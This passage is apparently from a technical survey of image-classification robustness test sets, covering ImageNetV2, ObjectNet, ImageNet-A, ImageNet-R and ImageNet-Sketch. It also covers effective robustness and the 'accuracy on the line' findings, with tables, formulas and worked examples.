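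Kar and colleagues used the same kind of control to study partly hidden objects. As they gradually covered each object, one segmentation model's score on a fridge hardly changed until half of the fridge was hidden, while its score on a couch fell steadily from the start. It would be tedious to collect real photographs of the same couch at every stage of being covered.

Simulation also saves labelling, which took an average of 3.3 hours per ACDC picture, or about 13,000 hours for the whole dataset. The annotators had to consult the clear-weather picture and the original video to label areas they could not make out in the fog or the dark.

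## New images for the ImageNet classes, 2018 to 2021

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES start from existing ImageNet pictures, so the object, its surroundings and the composition stay the same. To vary these too, researchers need new pictures of the same classes. Five such test sets appeared in 2019 and 2020.

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr photographs, gathered by ImageNet's own procedure |
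| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 113 | household objects, photographed to instructions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | art, toys and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | sketch-like drawings |

A change of distribution is one possible reason that accuracy falls on all five datasets. The new pictures may also be harder for people, some may have wrong labels, and ImageNet-A was deliberately built from pictures that a model had failed on.

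### Repeating ImageNet's procedure

By 2018, researchers had been tuning models on the same 50,000 validation images for years. Some of the progress might therefore have been adaptive overfitting, in which models improve on those particular images but not on others like them. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They copied the validation set because, unlike the training set, it came almost entirely from one source, the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team

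1. searched Flickr for the WordNet names of each class, mainly among photographs from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release,
2. showed the 208,145 results to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48 and asked them to select the pictures that showed the class,
3. removed near-duplicates,
4. chose ten pictures per class, and
5. checked every chosen picture by hand and replaced unsuitable ones, over 33 rounds.

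They sorted the search results by upload date, because Flickr's relevance ranking might itself use a model trained on ImageNet.

At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. The grids also contained original validation images, so the team could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in each class and choose new pictures to match. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new ones would come from that range. The team matched each class separately because workers readily recognised African elephants but often took "nail", the fastener, to mean a fingernail.

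| Model | Validation set | ImageNetV2 | Loss in points | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30, 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |

Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop they equate with about five years of progress.

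To look for the cause, they split the difference between a model's errors on the two test sets into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the model's error, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they came from. L_S − L_D measures adaptive overfitting, and L_D − L_D′ measures the difference between the distributions. L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error, which is only about one percentage point for 10,000 images.

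The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, which is evidence against overfitting as the main cause, because the newest models had benefited from the most tuning. Recht and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks with part of the training set held out. Top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on the held-out pictures, 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2, so there was no sign that the validation images had become unusually easy. The researchers accept that they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

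That left the distributions. From the same Flickr candidates, the team drew two more test sets with higher selection frequencies.

| Version of the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most often selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

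The range of about 14 points is as wide as the range among nearly all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks tested. How much accuracy drops on ImageNetV2 therefore depends heavily on whether the matching worked.

### Noise in the selection frequencies

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching didn't work. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture. ImageNet's builders had already filtered the validation images for quality, while the Flickr candidates still included many poor examples. A Flickr picture with a good score is therefore more likely to owe it to chance than a validation image with the same score.

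An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 validation images are clear, but only 200 of 1,000 Flickr candidates are. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers select a picture is 19.4% if it is clear and 12.1% if it is unclear.

| Pictures that eight of ten workers select | Clear | Unclear | Share clear | Average true selection frequency |
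|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 155 | 24 | 87% | 86% |
| Flickr candidates | 39 | 97 | 29% | 69% |

All these pictures have a measured score of 0.8. A researcher who matches them on that score will often pair a clear validation picture with an unclear Flickr one. The researcher can't detect the mistake from the original ten answers, because they give both pictures the same score.

Asking more workers reduces the bias. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the matched test set is a mixture of pictures distributed like ImageNet's and pictures distributed like Flickr's. The Flickr share is

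(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If α and β are both 2, the Flickr share is 4/14, or 29%, with ten workers and 4/44, or 9%, with forty.

The team then showed pictures from both test sets to new workers, forty per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the validation images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Better pay and stricter screening of workers may explain why both figures rose, but they don't easily explain why the validation images now scored higher than ImageNetV2, since the workers didn't know which set a picture came from. Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers' answers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points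 to 14.

To correct for the bias, the researchers reweighted ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies matched those of the validation set. This reduced the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7, without adjusting for the noise that remains in forty answers. They then used two statistical methods to adjust for that noise, which gave estimates of 4.6 and 3.6 points. The lower estimate, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points, would mean that selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

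This correction changes the explanation for the models' mistakes, but they still got more wrong on ImageNetV2, which contains real photographs with carefully checked labels. ImageNetV2 is not a faithful copy of the validation set, however, because people match its pictures to their labels less readily. Recht and colleagues had suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. The remaining 3.6 points could come from another difference in the pictures, from overfitting, or from noise that the correction missed, such as some workers being more willing than others to select any picture. After the correction, newer models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older ones, which weakens one argument against overfitting, but they don't lose more either.

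Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues show validation images that none of 36 workers selected as matching their label, and some appear to be mislabelled. Recht and colleagues removed mislabelled images from ImageNetV2 but not from the validation set. This should have made accuracy higher on ImageNetV2, unless the models had learned the same labelling mistakes from the training set.

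Checking the images by hand raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the new set by about four points. Besides removing wrong labels, the team rejected drawings, blurry pictures and images of small or hidden objects. They also replaced some of the great white shark images after finding that about half showed statues or museum models.

### Household objects from unusual angles

ImageNetV2 still reflects the habits of people who post photographs on Flickr. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to reduce the influence of some of these habits. They asked crowdworkers to take new photographs and controlled the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). A chair might lie on its side, for instance, in a room where people rarely keep chairs. Classifiers then get no help from spurious cues in an object's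 usual surroundings. As an example of reliance on such cues, *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021) describes classifiers that fail to recognise wolves without snow.

ObjectNet uses only objects that many people own and can move indoors, and that are not too large, small, fragile or dangerous, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). It therefore includes chairs and teapots, but not the animals that make up much of ImageNet. Its licence forbids researchers from fine-tuning models on it. The same paper gives the original result as a drop of about 40–45% from ImageNet performance for the best models of the time, on the classes the two datasets share.

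*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) dispute what caused this drop. Both argue that Barbu and colleagues confused recognising an object with detecting it in a cluttered scene. ObjectNet pictures often show several objects, while ImageNet pictures often show only one. A classifier has to give one label to the whole picture, so if the target is a teapot on a table, it may answer "table" and be marked wrong. For *Contemplating real-world object classification*, annotators drew a box around each target object, and the models saw only the part inside it. This crop removes most of the clutter and makes the object larger, but leaves its rotation and the viewpoint unchanged.

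The paper suggests that the drop could occur only because the models were trained on individual objects. This seems too strong, since the objects in ObjectNet also vary more in contrast, rotation, scale and how much of them is hidden. *Spoken ObjectNet* provides some separate evidence. Models that match pictures with spoken descriptions also did worse on ObjectNet, and that paper attributes this to the controls as well as to the change of dataset.

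Researchers couldn't tell from the whole-picture score alone how many "wrong" answers named something that was really there, because nobody had listed every object in each ObjectNet picture. *Contemplating real-world object classification* reports top-5 as well as top-1 scores, which partly allows for such answers.

### Filtering against a ResNet-50

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that fool a ResNet-50. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, so that confusing two of them would be a serious mistake. They then

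1. downloaded pictures that users had labelled with these classes, from sources including Flickr and iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations,
2. ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture, and discarded the picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%,
3. kept at most fifteen examples of each particular mistake, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx, and
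4. selected clear pictures of a single class by hand.

For dragonflies, the researchers began with 81,413 pictures. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, limiting repeated mistakes left 1,452, and they picked 80 of these.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| VGG-19 | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
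| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% |

Classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The researchers estimate that the graduate students who worked on the dataset would also reach about 90% on ImageNet-A.

ResNet-50 scores very low on ImageNet-A largely because of how the team selected the pictures. The networks used as the filter score zero because the team kept only pictures they got wrong, and a new network with the same design and training data tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of a large collection. On the pictures the first model got wrong, the second would get 90% right if their mistakes were unrelated, but only 20% if they shared four-fifths of their mistakes. A score on ImageNet-A therefore depends on how closely a model resembles ResNet-50 as well as on how good it is.

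ResNet-50 is almost 20 points more accurate than AlexNet on the full validation set but only 0.4 points ahead on ImageNet-A, because the filter removed the pictures on which ResNet-50 would have done better. A model of a different design may gain several points just by making different mistakes from ResNet-50. But even DeiT-base misclassified more than 70% of the pictures, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that models of many designs share weaknesses.

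The score also does not estimate how often a model fails on photographs in general, because the filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly pictures before anyone looked at them. The filter also concentrates wrong labels, so the remaining pictures had to be checked by hand. If 1% of the original dragonfly labels were wrong, about 814 pictures would be mislabelled, and nearly all of them would probably pass the filter, since a network's prediction is unlikely to match a wrong label. They would then make up about 9% of the 8,925 pictures that remained.

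After viewing tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that networks associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and gave one swimming alligator different labels from one video frame to the next. Methods that had worked on ImageNet-C helped little. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.8%, and stylised training pictures added only 0.13 points. Training first on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many pictures, gave 11.4%. Fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A brought no clear improvement on the remaining 20%, which suggests that the pictures don't share one easily learned peculiarity.

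### Drawings, paintings and toys

ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude paintings and drawings, so such images are well outside the training distribution of a model trained only on ImageNet. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method that discourages a network from relying on colour and texture in small patches. The method penalises the network when its early layers, which process only such patches, can already predict the label. The test set has 50 sketch-like pictures for each of the 1,000 classes (Riaz and Smeaton, 2025, *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation*).

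AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 12.0%, and the new method raised it to 13.1%. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports larger gains. Passing training pictures through random filters raised the accuracy of a slightly weaker AlexNet from 10.3% to 18.1%, and training on stylised pictures gave 17.6%. Disrupting the texture of training pictures evidently helps networks recognise sketches, though their accuracy remained low.

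ImageNet-R, where R stands for "renditions", covers a wider range of styles. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched mainly Flickr with phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", and looked for origami, embroidery, tattoos, sculptures and toys. Mechanical Turk workers picked out the correct pictures, and graduate students checked them. The researchers also added line drawings from an earlier collection, apparently ImageNet-Sketch, after removing mirrored duplicates, completely black pictures and the whole "pirate ship" class, which showed the wrong thing.

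ImageNet-R uses only 200 classes, partly because annotators would struggle to tell a rendition of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-Sketch has this problem because it covers all 1,000 classes. If a drawing leaves out the detail that separates two breeds, the picture doesn't show which label is correct, and a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model.

The table gives ResNet-50's top-1 error on ImageNet-R and on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes.

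| Training | ImageNet-R | Ordinary pictures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 68.6% | 25.1% | 43.5 |
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 7.9% | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-21K first | 62.8% | 7.0% | 55.8 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 8.1% | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 7.1% | 51.8 |
| Stylised images | 58.5% | 8.9% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 7.5% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 8.0% | 45.2 |

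Adversarial training has the smallest gap but the highest error on both kinds of picture. As with relative mCE, the gap alone can make a weak model look robust.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment in the same paper. It passes a training picture through a network that normally reproduces or sharpens pictures, and randomly changes that network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points, which is good evidence against some researchers' claim that training on altered pictures can't help with natural shifts. Ten times as much ordinary training data reduced the error by only about one point. Training on a billion Instagram pictures could help more, but Instagram contains many renditions, so renditions are more familiar to a model trained on it.

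The researchers conclude that varied augmentations help because they make networks less dependent on natural texture. ImageNet-R can't isolate the effect of texture, though, since a toy or an origami figure also differs from the real object in shape, colour and surroundings.

To see whether the gains extended to other natural shifts, the team collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Results on these photographs tracked results on ImageNet-C's simulated blur. The team also trained networks to recognise types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in North America. Error rates roughly doubled on shopfronts in France, and none of the augmentations helped much.

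## How accuracy on shifted images relates to ordinary accuracy, from 2020

A better image classifier usually does better on every test set. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 28 points on ImageNetV2, but also by 26 points on the ordinary validation set. Its higher score on ImageNetV2 may therefore show only that it is a better classifier, not that it handles the shift unusually well. Anyone who claims that a training method makes models robust has to separate these two effects.

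### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues proposed a way to relate accuracy on shifted images to ordinary accuracy in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They give the example of two models, one with 80% accuracy on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and another with 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, while the first model's drops by only 5.

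They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary pictures and acc₂ its accuracy on shifted ones. The baseline curve β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with that ordinary accuracy. To find β, the researchers plot many models that had neither special robustness training nor extra data, and fit a straight line through them.

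Some researchers rescale both accuracies with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), before fitting a line to them. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's mistakes and increases the logit by 0.20, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them and increases it by 0.75. Other researchers use the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the ends of the scale similarly.

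The ImageNetV2 results of Recht and colleagues are enough for a rough version of the calculation. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the validation set and 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and PNASNet scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The line through these two points is

logit(shifted) = 0.91 · logit(ordinary) − 0.48

It predicts 61.8% for VGG-19 and 66.5% for ResNet-152, whose real scores on ImageNetV2 were 61.9% and 67.0%. Now take two invented models:

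| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 65% | 62.7% | +2.3 points |
| Model B | 80% | 66% | 68.6% | −2.6 points |

Model B is more accurate on the shifted pictures, but less accurate than an ordinary network of its strength would be.

Relative mCE, the ImageNet-C score that subtracts clean error, also tries to correct for ordinary accuracy, but it treats the same loss in percentage points as equally bad at every level of accuracy. By this measure, PNASNet's loss of 10.7 points on ImageNetV2 would be 86% of AlexNet's 12.5, and PNASNet would appear more robust. Yet both networks lie on the line by construction, and most of the networks between them also fall on it. Effective robustness compares a model with others of the same ordinary accuracy, but the result depends on which models are in the baseline.

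Like relative mCE, it can flatter a bad model. *Accuracy on the Line* describes a classifier that sometimes ignores the picture and guesses. If PNASNet guessed at random on a quarter of all pictures, its accuracy would fall to 62.2% on the validation set and 54.2% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 49.3%, so the damaged network gains nearly five points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy that a method causes:

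τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f′ is the model with the method and f the same model without it. For the guessing PNASNet, τ is −18 points. A useful method needs positive values of both ρ and τ.

### 204 models and seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues collected 204 ImageNet models, including 78 ordinary ones, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data, and evaluated them in 213 conditions, most of them simulated. The seven natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from two collections of video frames. In two of the video tests, the model labels one frame per video. In the other two, it fails if it mislabels that frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames.

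On ImageNetV2, the baseline line accounted for practically all the variation among ordinary models (r² = 1.00). The fit was nearly as good on ObjectNet and one set of single video frames (0.95 each). It was weaker on the second set of frames (0.83), whose classes match ImageNet's less well. The table gives results for some of the models, with corruption accuracy averaged over all the simulated corruptions.

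| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 82.7% | 60.8% | +1.6 |
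| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million Google images | 88.3% | – | +1.1 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points, but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by less than one point. That small gain may not come from the two methods, since ResNet-50 networks that different teams trained without any robustness method vary in effective robustness from −0.8 to +0.3 points.

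Extra training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. EfficientNet-L2, trained on about 300 times as many images as ImageNet has, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. The ResNet-101 trained on Google's images showed no such gain. Five networks trained first on the full ImageNet, with over 21,000 classes, all fell slightly below the line.

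To study the effect of data in a controlled way, Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet training set, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness didn't change. More pictures of the same kind apparently move a model along the line, so any gain from the large collections probably comes from their variety. But the experiment only made ImageNet smaller, so it can't rule out that extra data might start to raise effective robustness beyond ImageNet's size.

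The video tests with neighbouring frames show why τ is needed. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one collection and 4.9 on the other. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s gave steadier answers from frame to frame, but on average they were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network on the first collection and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

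The relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A bends at ResNet-50's accuracy, because ImageNet-A's makers used that network to filter its images. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy goes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The researchers therefore had to fit a separate line on each side of the bend.

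### Simulated corruptions as a guide to natural shifts

If robustness to simulated corruptions carried over to natural shifts, models above the line for corruptions should also be above the line for natural shifts. Taori and colleagues calculated the correlation for models outside the baseline, and later added ImageNet-R to the comparison.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
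|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, first collection | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, second collection | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) concludes that there is often little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. This is fair for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but less so for single video frames, where the correlation of 0.61 accounts for over a third of the variation.

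Some single corruptions predict better than the average does. Brightness, applied through the saved files, has a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2. However, training on brightened pictures doesn't necessarily make a network more robust, since a ResNet-50 trained this way has an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2. Training on changes of colour saturation similarly did little for video. Those changes lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 12 points and that of a network trained on them by only 1 point, but the two networks lost 19 and 18 points respectively when labelling neighbouring video frames.

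Ordinary accuracy can make robustness seem to transfer from one kind of shift to another much more strongly than it does. An earlier team found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 after correcting for ordinary accuracy, although they also used more carefully cleaned videos, which may explain part of the difference.

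### The dispute over data augmentation

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues presented their results as evidence against an early version of Taori and colleagues' study. They pointed out that DeepAugment and AugMix improved a ResNet-50's performance on ImageNet-R and on naturally blurry photographs, and they called ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

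The two teams' measurements mostly agree. Taori and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50 and found a large effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues also found shifts on which augmentation failed. Besides the French shopfronts, they tested DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs that differ from the training pictures in garment size, viewpoint, zoom or the amount hidden from view. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 without the shift and 55.1 with it. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, so the gain was no larger under the shift than without it.

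The two groups draw different conclusions from mixed results. Taori and colleagues look for methods that help consistently and find almost none. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that no method helps everywhere, but take success on two natural shifts as proof that gains on simulated corruptions can carry over. The kind of change seems to matter more than whether it is simulated. Augmentation alters texture and fine detail, so it helps when the test pictures differ in those ways, as drawings and blurry photographs do. It doesn't teach a network what unfamiliar subjects, such as French pharmacies, look like. The choice of models matters too. The correlation for ImageNet-R rises from 0.35 to 0.76 when Taori and colleagues leave out the adversarially trained networks and those trained on more data.

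Some of Taori and colleagues' own results fit this reading. On the second video collection, training on JPEG-compressed images raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.3 points and gave it 5.4 points of effective robustness. They don't know why, and the same training didn't help on the other natural shifts.

Researchers also disagree about extra data. Training first on a billion Instagram pictures reduced a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this result little weight because Instagram contains many renditions. Taori and colleagues give the same warning but still include the Instagram networks among the most robust.

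### Straight lines across thousands of models

*Accuracy on the Line* extended the search for such trends beyond ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on images from its training distribution and on shifted images, and plotted the two accuracies on probit scales. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted images that a straight-line fit accounts for.

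| Training set | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of CIFAR-10's collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wild animals, after ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wild animals, from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

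On CIFAR-10.2, even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, lay on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on a small part of the training set moved it along the line but not off it.

Existing theory didn't predict this. Its guarantees have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

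where D is the training distribution, D′ the shifted one, and d a distance between them. If the distance is large, the bound allows two models with equal ordinary accuracy to differ greatly on shifted pictures. In these experiments, the accuracy after the shift was much lower but still easy to predict.

Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour slides, networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Strong augmentation narrowed this range but didn't eliminate it. On CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others on the wild animals, though not on the satellite images. The researchers suggest this is because ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions, while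 satellite pictures are all taken from above.

Where the linear trend holds, the best model on ordinary images will also be the best on shifted ones, and only a model above the line shows more robustness than its ordinary accuracy predicts. The trend would also help explain why plain training did as well as its rivals in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on the trend to estimate accuracy on shifted images from how often pairs of models agree on them, without needing labels for those images.

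### A simple case in which the line follows

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each picture is a list x of d numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y·μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in a list θ, adds up the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the total.

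For a picture of class 1, the total is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The classifier is right when the total is positive, so

acc_D = Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), or Φ⁻¹(acc_D) = θ·μ / σ‖θ‖

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the probit. The shift then changes the mean and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + κΔ, σ′ = γσ

Here α shrinks or stretches the difference between the classes, γ changes the spread, and κ sets the size of a move in a random direction Δ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

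Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (κ/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The last factor measures how closely the classifier's weights line up with the random direction. When the number of dimensions d is large, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so this factor is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions. Dropping this small term leaves a straight line with slope α/γ, whichever weights the classifier uses. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 84.1% ordinary accuracy (a probit of 1) scores 75.8% after the shift, and one with 97.7% (a probit of 2) scores 91.9%.

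The derivation also shows how models can depart from the line. An attacker who knows the weights can choose Δ to align with them. A network pretrained on other data may have learned something about Δ, and can then lie above the line. The shift may also change the spread by different amounts in different directions. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and little in others, while Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction. The noise therefore does more harm to a classifier that relies on directions with little variation.

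Miller and colleagues tested this last explanation on CIFAR-10. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good support for one part of the theory. They don't claim that photographs follow normal distributions, and the theory can't be used to predict which natural shifts will produce a line.

### Higher ordinary accuracy, lower shifted accuracy

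Accuracy on shifted images can also fall as ordinary accuracy rises, if the models differ in how much they rely on a spurious cue that helps on the training distribution but misleads on the shifted images. A large earlier study had found no such case across many datasets. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers had missed such cases because they tested too narrow a range of models.

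They re-examined Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They froze each network and retrained its last layer many times, with different seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals in the training data and lowered it on the new one.

These differences were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features:

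L = L_classification + λ · Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(x) · ∇gⱼ(x)

The gradient ∇gᵢ(x) shows which features of picture x layer i responds to, and the product is large when two layers respond to the same features. The resulting classifiers covered a much wider range. As ordinary accuracy increased, accuracy on images from the new hospital rose and then fell.

Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the classifiers trained normally for ten passes. The downward trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band, as in the earlier study, because the differences between networks hid the trend within each one.

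Camelyon17 was already a known exception to the upward line, and the clearest trends there came from classifiers that the researchers had deliberately trained to differ from one another. The researchers partly answered this objection by testing five more datasets with standard training methods. They found inverse trends of varying strength on four, including Waterbirds, an artificial test with birds pasted onto backgrounds. These findings don't contradict the results on ImageNetV2, but they do count against a common way of choosing models. On Waterbirds, a model saved when its ordinary accuracy peaks is less accurate under the shift than it could have been, and researchers who choose every model this way can't discover that better ones exist.

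Mistakes in the training labels may have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no information about the class, can be enough to reverse the correlation. For a linear classifier, they prove a lower bound on the error after the shift and state when it is large. The reversal probably happens because a model can fit a mislabelled picture only by using something other than the object. This may do little harm on ordinary pictures but a lot once the irrelevant features change.

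### What a rising line implies about spurious cues

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark can't test whether a model avoids relying on spurious cues if ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together on it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network recognises the object correctly in 80% of pictures, but on some share of the pictures it relies on the background instead. In the training distribution, the background points to the right label 90% of the time. The last two columns give the network's accuracy on two shifted test sets, where the background points to the right label 85% and 10% of the time respectively.

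| Share of pictures judged by background | Ordinary accuracy | Background right 85% of the time | Background right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 45% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 10% |

On the first shifted set, the network that uses only the background scores best, and accuracy rises linearly with ordinary accuracy. A method that removed this spurious cue would therefore appear to make the network worse. Ignoring the cue improves the score only on the second set, where the cue is misleading and accuracy falls linearly as ordinary accuracy rises.

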